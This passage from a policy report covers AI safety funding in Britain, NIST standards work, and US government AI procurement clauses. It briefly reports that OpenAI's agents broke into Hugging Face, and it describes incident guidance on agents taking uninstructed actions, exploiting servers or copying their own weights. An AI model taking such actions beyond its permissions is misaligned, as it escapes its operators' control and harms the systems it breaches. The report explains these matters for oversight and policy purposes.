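| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Three years of research on growth and jobs |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Training |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | Uses of AI in public policy, starting with health |
| **Sum of these items** | **685** | |

The press reported different totals. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the plans of 24 October at about £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added the listed items up to £621 million, of which £415 million was for security. On Budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported a package of more than £700 million. Its two new items, the £40 million unit for rogue AI systems and the £24 million for public services, bring the listed sum to £685 million.

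At least £15 million is still unaccounted for. The most likely explanation is the government's promise of £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. If that funding ran for three years, the total would be £715 million, which fits the headline figure. But EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) points out that the government never explained how the £10 million a year relates to the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, so the two may overlap. The government also promised an unspecified sum for a cyber security centre in Manchester.

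Most of the package is not AI safety research. Using AI to look for pathogens or defend a hospital's network does not measure or reduce the dangers of the AI systems themselves, though it may protect people from criminals who use AI. The £120 million for UK AISI clearly meets the definition and is 17.5% of the listed sum. The unit for rogue systems is a less clear case, since its work will be more like policing than research. Including it raises the share to 23%.

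The Treasury did not divide the £120 million between the institute's own work and its grants, so the amount that will reach outside researchers is unknown. It also did not say what period the money covers. The full £120 million would be enough to repeat the first round of the Alignment Project four times.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the hardest item to classify. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will research biological risks "including those enabled by advances in AI". Some of that would be safety research. But the lab will initially work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, so for now it belongs with public health.

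The government also advertised up to £300 million for the laboratory, but only a third of that is public money. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither company's contribution is cash (Stan 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Each company sets the price of its own models, so £100 million of credits probably costs it much less than that to provide. A laboratory also cannot use such credits to pay its biologists or to buy a rival's model that suits the job better.

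### Private money

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, started with £15 million, more than the field's largest private funder spent in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that this funder, the American foundation Open Philanthropy, put about $12 million into technical work on alignment and oversight that year. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.

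The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its grants have become much larger. It gave $160 million, or about £120 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, to Resolution, whose leader, Geoffrey Irving, is UK AISI's chief scientist. That is as much as the Budget added for all of UK AISI, and more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project.

Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI called in after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million (about £27 million) grant from the foundation, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That one grant is as much as the Alignment Project's coalition of governments, companies and charities gathered for 60 projects.

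Private funders can move quickly and make large bets on a few people, but much of the next wave of their money depends on the AI industry doing well. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth. A crash would then cut the budgets of the people who check AI models, and might at the same time push companies to spend less on safety.

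Tax revenue is steadier than the value of a start-up's shares, which is a good reason to keep a public fund even when private donors are richer. But a public fund protects researchers only if the government keeps it open, and the Alignment Project's missing second round was a poor start.

All of these sums are small compared with what the companies spend. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called £27 million "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to Reuters, or roughly £25 million a day. The first round of the Alignment Project would have covered a little over one day of those expenses.

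The grants can still be useful because some kinds of research are cheap. An economist with a theory about incentives needs a salary and a few colleagues, and more money would not produce proportionally more theory. The small budget is a much bigger handicap for experiments on large models. £450,000 covers little of that work, so credits and model access from the companies become valuable.

### Company money in a public fund

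Four large technology companies help fund the Alignment Project. Anthropic and AWS joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The public funders are UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA and government bodies in Canada and Australia. The remaining funders are philanthropies and investors. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million fund and nearly half of its growth since the launch. The government and UK AISI gave no figures for the other funders when they announced the awards, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the fund is public money.

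This is partly what economists recommend, since a shared fund lets developers split a cost that none of them wants to pay alone. But contributions are voluntary, and Google DeepMind, which is not among the funders, can still use whatever the researchers publish.

The objection is that the companies may get influence as well as research. They could favour topics that suit their products over those that might embarrass them. Researchers who hope for another grant might soften their criticism without being asked. UK AISI is also in a delicate position, because it now raises money from OpenAI and Anthropic and needs their consent to test their unreleased models. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the pledges to doubts about digital sovereignty, meaning how far Britain can run its own affairs while relying on foreign technology companies.

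OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. The dates are consistent with this, since applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant, and experts had already reviewed the proposals. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects, so without it the fund might have supported 48 instead of 60. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the funders, helps to administer the money.

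OpenAI also gives reasons to pay for work it does not control. Its own staff concentrate on research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and it thinks outsiders are at least as well placed to pursue theoretical and exploratory ideas. It also wants others to be trying different approaches in case today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. This is a plausible motive, and it gives the company a reason not to interfere in the choice of projects.

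But the fund's rules are looser than OpenAI's promise. In the final assessment, the AI Security Institute lets each funder review and score applications "according to their own criteria". Other funders may also attach their own terms to the grants. Under these rules, a company that joined before the applications came in, as Anthropic and AWS did, could back the proposals it liked best. There is no evidence that either did so. The fund also offers start-ups investment from private funders, so some of its backers could profit from the projects they help to choose.

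An advisory board guides the project. Most of its members work at universities, but one is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and another runs Redwood Research. Bengio is also a member, and his non-profit, LawZero, won one of the grants. In the institute's account of the selection process, the board has no role, and Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, so LawZero may well have won on merit. The field is small, so most people qualified to advise a fund are also likely to apply to it or work for a company with an interest in the outcome.

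OpenAI's contribution therefore looks fairly harmless in the first round, mainly because it arrived so late. A company that paid at the start of a round, or whose money the fund needed to open one, would have much more influence. The institute could answer most of the objection by publishing how it scored the applications, how much each funder gave and which projects each one paid for.

The biosecurity laboratory will depend on companies far more than the Alignment Project, which gets a fifth of its resources from OpenAI. If OpenAI and Anthropic deliver everything they promised, they will supply two thirds of the laboratory's resources by stated value. The conflict of interest is milder while the laboratory uses their models to look for pathogens. It would become serious if the laboratory began to study whether those models help people make pathogens.

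## How do standards agencies influence developers?

Publicly funded researchers may find a better way to test a model, but no developer has to use it. Standards agencies publish such methods and hope that customers, insurers and courts will come to expect them. In the United States, NIST does much of this work for AI. Its testing agreements involve only a few companies, but any developer in the world can use its documents.

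### How NIST writes a standard

NIST usually starts by finding out what practitioners already do, through a workshop, a literature review or both. Its staff then write a draft and publish it for anyone to comment on. They revise the text, sometimes through a second or third public draft, and publish a final version, which they may update later.

NIST staff reviewed published research, consulted specialists and did their own research to prepare a draft on attacks against AI systems and the defences against them (NIST, 2026). NIST released the draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies the attacks and defines terms so that later standards can use the same vocabulary. Its number, SP 2400-102, belongs to a new series in which NIST replaces the term "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI).

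The work on incidents began on 14 May 2026, when NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere for a workshop on what to do when an AI system causes harm or comes under attack. NIST announced the workshop report almost six months later in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). By then, NIST and two security agencies had issued incident guidance for developers, so guidance does not always follow the workshop report.

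### Four kinds of document

People call all of these texts standards, but they do different jobs.

| Kind | What it sets out | Example | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement method | How to obtain and report a number | NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations | Repeat the measurement |
| Guideline | Good practice, which each company adapts | The incident guidance of October 2026 | Ask for records, though there is no pass or fail |
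| Management standard | Who in a company is responsible for what, and by which process | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | An auditor certifies the company |
| Technical specification | Exact features of a product | A protocol by which an AI agent proves whom it works for | Test the product |

A company could be certified for how it manages AI and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor examines how the company makes decisions, not the model itself. A measurement method can make two companies' results comparable, but someone still has to decide what result is good enough.

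### What NIST asks of developers

Most of NIST's work on AI risk builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023 on the orders of Congress. The framework covers many of the same topics as a management standard, but it is a guideline. In its four parts, a company decides who is responsible for risk ("govern"), works out what a system is for and whom it could hurt ("map"), tests the system ("measure"), and chooses which risks to reduce and which to accept ("manage"). The framework sets no limit on the risk a company may accept, so a developer could follow every step and still release a system that most people would consider too risky.

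The framework's content also depends on who is in office. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

Several later documents give more detail on the "measure" part. The draft AI 800-2 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST divides benchmarking into choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well where people work alongside the system.

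AI 800-3 then asks evaluators to be explicit about the statistics behind a score. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gets 50 of them right and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and running the test again would change nothing. But the 100 questions are only a sample of those that the authors could have written. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, the score has a standard error of

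√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. A developer that treats the first figure as if it were the second makes its result look far more certain than it is. NIST also suggests a family of statistical models that can estimate the ability of an AI system and the difficulty of each question together. These can give more precise answers, provided that the evaluator specifies them correctly.

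AI 800-4 covers monitoring after a model's release, when millions of people use it in ways its testers never tried. NIST used practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review to describe how companies monitor deployed systems and what they find difficult. The document is closer to a survey of the field than a set of instructions, but developers can compare their own monitoring with it.

The AI agent standards initiative is at an even earlier stage. Agents are AI systems that take actions on their own, such as sending email or running code. NIST wants them to act securely on behalf of their users and to work with one another, which will eventually need technical specifications. NIST began by asking for information. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* mentions a request for views on how to measure and improve the security of agents,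 and a separate project to adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to agents.

The incident guidance makes the most concrete demands of frontier developers. NIST's AI centre wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so breaks the limits its operator set. The agencies would not treat a hacker's hidden instructions as the primary cause of a control incident, because an agent that follows them is doing what someone instructed.

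The "rogue" agents in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) need not be hostile to cause an incident. An agent might exploit a badly configured server just to finish its task. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would also have counted as such an incident, as long as nobody had told them to do it.

The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. A developer should give an agent only the access it needs, run it on single-use machines where possible, and restrict its network connections to an approved list. The developer should watch closely for any way a model could copy its own trained weights. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security, and build a quick way to stop them. After an incident, it should preserve the evidence and check its containment before letting the agent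 resume. It should then tell the people affected, the government and the public.

These practices are all voluntary, including the report to the government. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) stresses that they are relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, the versions developers lend to government testers. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work and asked each organisation to set its own scoring in the meantime, so two companies could rate the same escape very differently.

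### Measuring uplift

A model may know a great deal about viruses but be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience, so testing the model alone is not enough. Evaluators also measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. NIST opened the first public draft of its guidance on such evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), for comment on 24 November 2026.

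The 90-day comment period closes on 22 February 2027. It is more than twice as long as the one NIST allowed for the draft on attacks, which seems right for a method that people still disagree about. NIST had already approached the subject differently in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of an earlier guideline, which includes appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

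The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. For example, a developer could recruit 40 students with no laboratory experience and ask them to grow a harmless virus, which takes some of the same skills as growing a dangerous one. A computer would randomly assign 20 of them to a control group that can use the internet, and the other 20 to a group that can use both the internet and the model. If the students chose their own group, the keenest might pick the model, and the effect of their keenness on the results would look like uplift.

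Two people in the control group succeed (10%), and five in the AI group (25%). The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.118

The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −8 to +38 points. The result is therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders beginners or one that raises their success rate by more than 33 percentage points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 22 points, so the developer could rule out zero effect.

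How many people are enough? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 25%, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² ≈ 97

The trial of 40 had about a fifth of that. Its result was "not statistically significant", which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that the model gives no help. A developer that wants to report no significant uplift can therefore improve its chances by running a small trial. A standard could remove this advantage by requiring developers to choose the sample size in advance and publish the full confidence interval.

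The baseline, or what people achieve without the model, matters just as much. Suppose that the AI group's success rate stays at 25% and only the control group's resources change:

| The control group may use | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 5 |
| The internet | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| The internet and last year's model | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 |

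Each of these comparisons is valid. The last shows what a new release adds to what people can already get, which helps a developer decide whether to release it. But if each model raises a beginner's chance of success by five percentage points over the one before, each release looks minor, even though four of them raise it from 10% to 30%. Evaluators need to keep one baseline fixed for years to see the total change.

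Even a large trial with a sensible baseline leaves some doubt. Growing a harmless virus may be easier or harder than growing a dangerous one. Students who rarely use chatbots may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. A trial can also take months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by then. Evaluators can state these limits, but statistical methods can't determine how much uplift is too much, so somebody still has to decide.

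### How a voluntary text gains force

A customer can make a guideline binding by writing it into a contract. For example, Pentagon contracts require suppliers to follow NIST's security requirements for sensitive but unclassified government information, which are not binding by themselves. A supplier that falsely claims to follow them risks a fraud case. AI testing is also starting to become part of government purchasing, through an agreement between NIST and the General Services Administration on evaluating models that federal agencies might buy.

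Insurers can ask applicants whether they follow a standard, and charge more or refuse cover if they don't. This works well only where insurers have enough past claims to know which practices reduce losses, and they have no past claims for catastrophic AI accidents. The largest developers may also prefer to cover their own losses instead of buying insurance.

Someone who sues a developer for negligence usually has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. A judge or jury can compare the developer's conduct with a published standard, even if the company never promised to follow it. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them. A developer that followed a weak standard could likewise be held liable.

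Two state laws passed in 2025 also give developers a reason to consult standards, though neither makes the standards compulsory. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation of the law can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. California requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans.

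The European Union goes further by giving some standards legal effect. The European Commission asks the official European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" that fills in the details of a law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to prove that its method is good enough, so most would rather follow the standard. The AI Act uses this system for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models.

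International bodies spread the same standards across countries. National delegations to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) negotiate and vote on drafts. A company can show an ISO certificate to customers almost anywhere, and World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. An American method that ISO adopted could therefore become part of another country's law without a vote in Congress.

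### What Congress pays for

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Its AI instructions, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, were to spend "no less than" $55 million on research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand this work through the AI centre. NIST could therefore have spent more than $55 million on the research, or given the centre less than $10 million, and still followed the instructions. Trade sites often report them as a fixed split of $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other AI research.

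The amounts come from an explanatory statement, not the act itself. Section 4 of the act (Congressional Record, 2026) gives that statement effect when agencies allocate the money.

NIST's total budget overstates what the agency has for its own work, because more than a third of it, about $663 million, goes to outside projects that members of Congress chose. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that funding for its laboratory programmes fell by $13.25 million to $843.9 million. The AI minimum is about 6.5% of that amount. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $729.2 million for the laboratories, a 14% cut, although NIST planned to protect AI work within it. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut the whole agency's budget by 29.6%, to $1.3 billion.

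The centre's existence also depends on a decision by the commerce secretary. S. 3952, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026, includes provisions on the centre and on voluntary AI standards.

### Too slow, too close to industry, too early?

Developers release models faster than NIST can finish a document. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after GLM-5.2, and the comment period on the uplift draft alone is longer than that. NIST's guidance on AI and cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile, has also taken longer than planned. NIST took comments on a preliminary version until 30 January 2026, and ClearanceJobs expected a fuller draft early in 2026 (*NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning*, 2025). In May a NIST manager still hoped to release the profile "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release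 of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). European standards bodies also missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for standards under the AI Act.

To speed up standard-setting, NIST staff write an early version of a standard, called a "zero draft", with help from the public and then hand it to a formal standards body. NIST is trying this for documentation, testing, and ways to label AI-generated content. Speed matters less for guidance that stays valid longer. Advice to use a control group will still apply after GLM-5.3 is obsolete, whereas a list of approved security settings may be outdated within a year. When the agencies were in a hurry, they published the incident guidance five months after the workshop.

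The complaint that industry has too much influence over standards is harder to answer. Committees need people who can spend years on technical drafts, and large companies can afford to send them, while small charities and university departments usually can't. The companies may then write down what they already do and call it best practice. But they know the systems best, and nobody will adopt a standard that is impossible to follow. At NIST, agency staff write the text and anyone may comment. Academic researchers, for example, used the consultation on AI 800-2 to argue that benchmarks measure accuracy but not reliability. Outsiders have less influence once a zero draft reaches a committee where companies have more seats.

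NIST acknowledges that the science of AI evaluation is unsettled. It wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST lists basic open questions, including when one AI system can reliably judge another and how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. In NIST's *Outline* of a future testing standard, staff moved specific methods to an appendix, partly because some were immature.

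An early standard does the most damage when a law or a court relies on it, because companies then have a reason to keep using a poor method after researchers have found a better one. But until there is a common method, each developer can choose the test that makes its model look best, and nobody can compare the results. It makes sense to agree early on definitions and on how to report uncertainty, which are easy to correct, and to set pass marks once the measurements are better.

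Nobody has much evidence yet on whether AI standards work as intended. A January report by NIST (2026) describes how researchers could evaluate a standard's impact, with examples.

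## How do purchasing rules reach AI developers?

A government contract can make NIST's guidance binding and can also cover matters the guidance leaves open, such as who owns the data or what a chatbot may refuse to do. But agencies often buy AI from a reseller or cloud company instead of the developer, so their terms may have to pass through several contracts before they reach the company that trained the model.

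### How a contract term travels

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. To reach other firms, the government requires its main contractor, called the prime contractor, to include certain terms in its contracts with suppliers. This is called flowdown. The suppliers may have to do the same with their own suppliers.

A hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits orders a chatbot from a reseller to answer claimants' questions. The chatbot runs on a cloud provider's servers, and the provider sends each question to the model's developer. The order contains an incident rule like one that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for US federal agencies, drafted in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require that the agency be told of any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours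 of its discovery, and then updated daily until the incident was over.

By signing, the reseller becomes responsible for incidents on computers it does not run. It therefore puts the rule into its contract with the cloud provider, which puts it into its contract with the developer. One Monday morning, the developer's staff find that an intruder has been reading claimants' questions. If all three contracts simply allow 72 hours from discovery, and each firm starts counting when it hears the news, the agency may not find out for

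3 × 72 = 216 hours

or nine days. To meet the agency's deadline, the three allowances have to add up to 72 hours or less, for example 24 hours each. The developer then has to accept a deadline three times as strict as the government's, to satisfy a reseller that is probably much smaller than itself.

The Pentagon's cybersecurity clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), sets the same 72-hour deadline but avoids this problem by having a subcontractor report directly to the department and then give the report number to the company above it. GSA's draft also let either the contractor or the company behind it report, but the contractor remained responsible for that company's compliance.

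If the developer reports late, the agency can't enforce the deadline directly because it has no contract with the developer. The agency can end the reseller's order or claim damages from the reseller. The reseller can then try to recover its losses from the cloud provider, which can do the same with the developer. Each claim depends on the terms of the contract between the two parties. A large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for a small reseller, which must then accept the risk or not bid.

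If the model is open-weight, there may be no contract with its developer. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the flowdown duties for developers of these models unworkable. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that firms offering language models as a service probably could not comply either, unless they built custom systems for the government.

### The White House rules behind the clause

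The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies how to use and buy AI. The Biden administration issued a memorandum on use in March 2024 and one on purchasing that autumn. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025. These memoranda bind agencies. They affect companies only when an agency writes their requirements into a contract.

The current memorandum on use, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and make sure a person can intervene. If the system falls short, the agency has to stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. The developer has much of the information an agency needs for this, so GSA's March draft required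 contractors to supply documents for the impact assessment.

The memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier, prefer American AI, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. The law firm Wiley traces GSA's clause to this memorandum in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

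In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, OMB told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 turns these instructions into terms that a contracting officer can add to an order. GSA (2026) published a revision of its March draft in the Federal Register on 17 June and asked for comments. It received more than 75 comments over the summer. GSA released the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October.

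GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation" from its own regulations, which let it act before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through rulemaking, with more public comment. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) reported that GSA planned to include it in the November update of its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

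Several law firms followed the changes, among them Alston & Bird, Venable (2026) and Jenner & Block, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The main differences are these:

| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI sold to the government, and AI the contractor uses to do the work | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Language models the government is buying, including those in office software, but not a contractor's internal tools |
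| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors "maximize" use of models under US control, and may use incidental foreign components | Foreign-control terms remain, but need not flow down for fully open models or open-source components |
| Companies that must comply | The contractor answers for every company behind the AI | Four types of company, with flowdown or a written assurance | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
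| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, with most references to the principles gone |
| Reporting a breach of the clause | No deadline | 72 hours, for any known breach | 72 hours, for a material breach |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

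Hardly any supplier could have met the March rule on foreign AI. As Jenner & Block pointed out, it covered foreign open-source components inside an American system, and most AI software uses code by people in many countries. The June criteria instead concerned control. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that contractors had to favour models from companies incorporated in the United States, where no foreign government could compel disclosure of government data. The final exemption for fully open models is narrow because it requires developers to publish their training data and code as well as the model's weights, which few leading developers do.

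The change to flowdown may matter most to developers. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. In the benefits example, the developer receives claimants' questions, so the clause applies to it. But a cloud company can run a copy of a model on its own servers without sending the developer any customer data. Under the definition Wiley describes, that developer would not be a subcontractor, so the terms would not extend past the cloud provider. This is reasonable for confidentiality rules but makes less sense for a duty to report weakened safeguards, because the developer is the company most likely to know about them.

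### Refusals, lawful purposes and incidents

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing this condition at the time. Few laws limit what an official may ask a chatbot, so the licence would have overridden most of a developer's usage rules.

Under the licence, the system "must not refuse" a request because of the company's discretionary policies. GSA added that a developer would not have to retrain its model or change its weights, so the ban would have applied mainly to the filters and account rules around the model. For example, a developer might have had to switch off a filter that blocked detailed questions about pathogens, but the model could still have refused some of them because of its training. Parties to an individual order could agree to change the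 licence and the refusal ban, but not the incident or neutrality rules, so a developer with enough bargaining power could have asked for an exception.

By June, GSA had pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA may also have withdrawn the refusal ban, since it was part of the same paragraph. Will's account of the final text does not mention either provision returning, but this is only weak evidence that GSA dropped both permanently.

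The final clause still overrides a company's terms of service where the two conflict. How much this affects a developer depends on the licence. For example, a usage policy against mass surveillance conflicts with the clause only if another term entitles the government to use the model for surveillance.

In the final text, the 72-hour deadline applies to material violations of the clause. A security incident is not necessarily a violation, because an intruder can get in even when every company has followed the rules. Whatever the clause requires about break-ins, approved cloud services must also follow the incident procedures of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products. The March draft gave FedRAMP's procedures priority over its own where they conflicted.

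The clause still centers on data protection. The March draft gave the government ownership of what officials typed in and what the system produced, banned companies from training models on it, and restricted which of their staff could look at it. The OMB memorandum already required limits on training, so GSA could not easily drop them. The final text also protects "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works, even if no single record reveals much. For example, a sudden run of questions about one country's ports could reveal a military plan.

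The final neutrality terms omit most of the detail in March's draft. The draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", whereas the final text calls for accuracy and an admission of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a supplier, though less easily than before. The government's right to suspend a model at any time adds to that pressure.

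### Which terms are about safety?

Most of the clause protects the government as a customer. The data terms keep its information confidential, and the March draft's rules on open formats made it easier to change suppliers. The foreign-control terms are meant partly to prevent espionage and partly to favour American industry. A smaller group of terms could make the AI itself safer, at least in government use.

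One purchasing rule requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes a model's answers less truthful. Because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, the agency may already have been using the changed model for some time.

The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as officials use it. Before a model is retired, the agency should get time to try its replacement, at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide this trial period. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the new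 model. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire one of its models 61 days later. That left room for a 30-day trial, but a reseller could not have insisted on it.

For AI agents, the clause requires a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which models it used, where it looked for information and which human reviewers had access. The summary could help investigators find out how an agent deleted the wrong files. It would not necessarily show why, and GSA states that it is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning.

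The March draft included versions of all these terms, which survived two rounds of comments, mostly with softer wording. For example, contractors originally had to provide tools for the government's tests, but now only have to make "best efforts" to do so. The terms probably survived partly because they place little burden on developers. They do not require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, or to protect anyone other than the government customer, so a model that helped a private customer plan a cyberattack could satisfy all of them.

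### Testing before buying

A right to test a model is useful only to an agency that knows how to test one. In March 2026 the American centre at NIST agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform GSA opened in August 2025 to let federal employees try models from several companies. The centre therefore also helps the government decide which products to buy.

A developer could lose sales because of a poor test result on USAi if agencies look at the results and have an acceptable alternative.

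Under this arrangement, developers might also share less with the centre if they feared that a finding from its voluntary tests would reach a buyer. Clearly separating the two kinds of work would reduce the problem.

A buyer also needs a different test from the centre's usual ones, because it has to know how the product behaves with its safeguards on and its settings chosen for officials. The March draft let the government keep its test questions secret. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the questions, but makes it hard to challenge a score the developer thinks is wrong.

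### Britain's market for independent testing

British public bodies rely more on guidance. The government published guidelines on buying AI in 2020 and an *AI Playbook* for civil servants in February 2025. The playbook tells teams to involve purchasing specialists from the start and to keep meaningful human control over a system at the right stages. Because this is guidance, each public body decides which safety terms to ask for, so a developer may get different requests from a hospital and a ministry.

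A hospital or local council usually can't test a frontier model itself. The British government wants these buyers to be able to rely on independent firms that check AI systems and report on them, much as auditors check a company's accounts. It calls this work AI assurance. In 2024 it counted 524 firms in the country's AI assurance market, which together added about £1 billion to the economy.

In September 2025 the government published a plan to develop this market. It would bring together industry and professional bodies to write a code of ethics for people who do assurance work, agree what skills they need, and work out what information they should get from developers. It also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to help develop new methods. Divided equally among the 524 firms, the fund would provide

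£11 million / 524 ≈ £21,000

each, so it can pay for some promising projects but cannot support the whole market. It is also less than a tenth of the £120 million that the October 2026 Budget gave the AI Security Institute.

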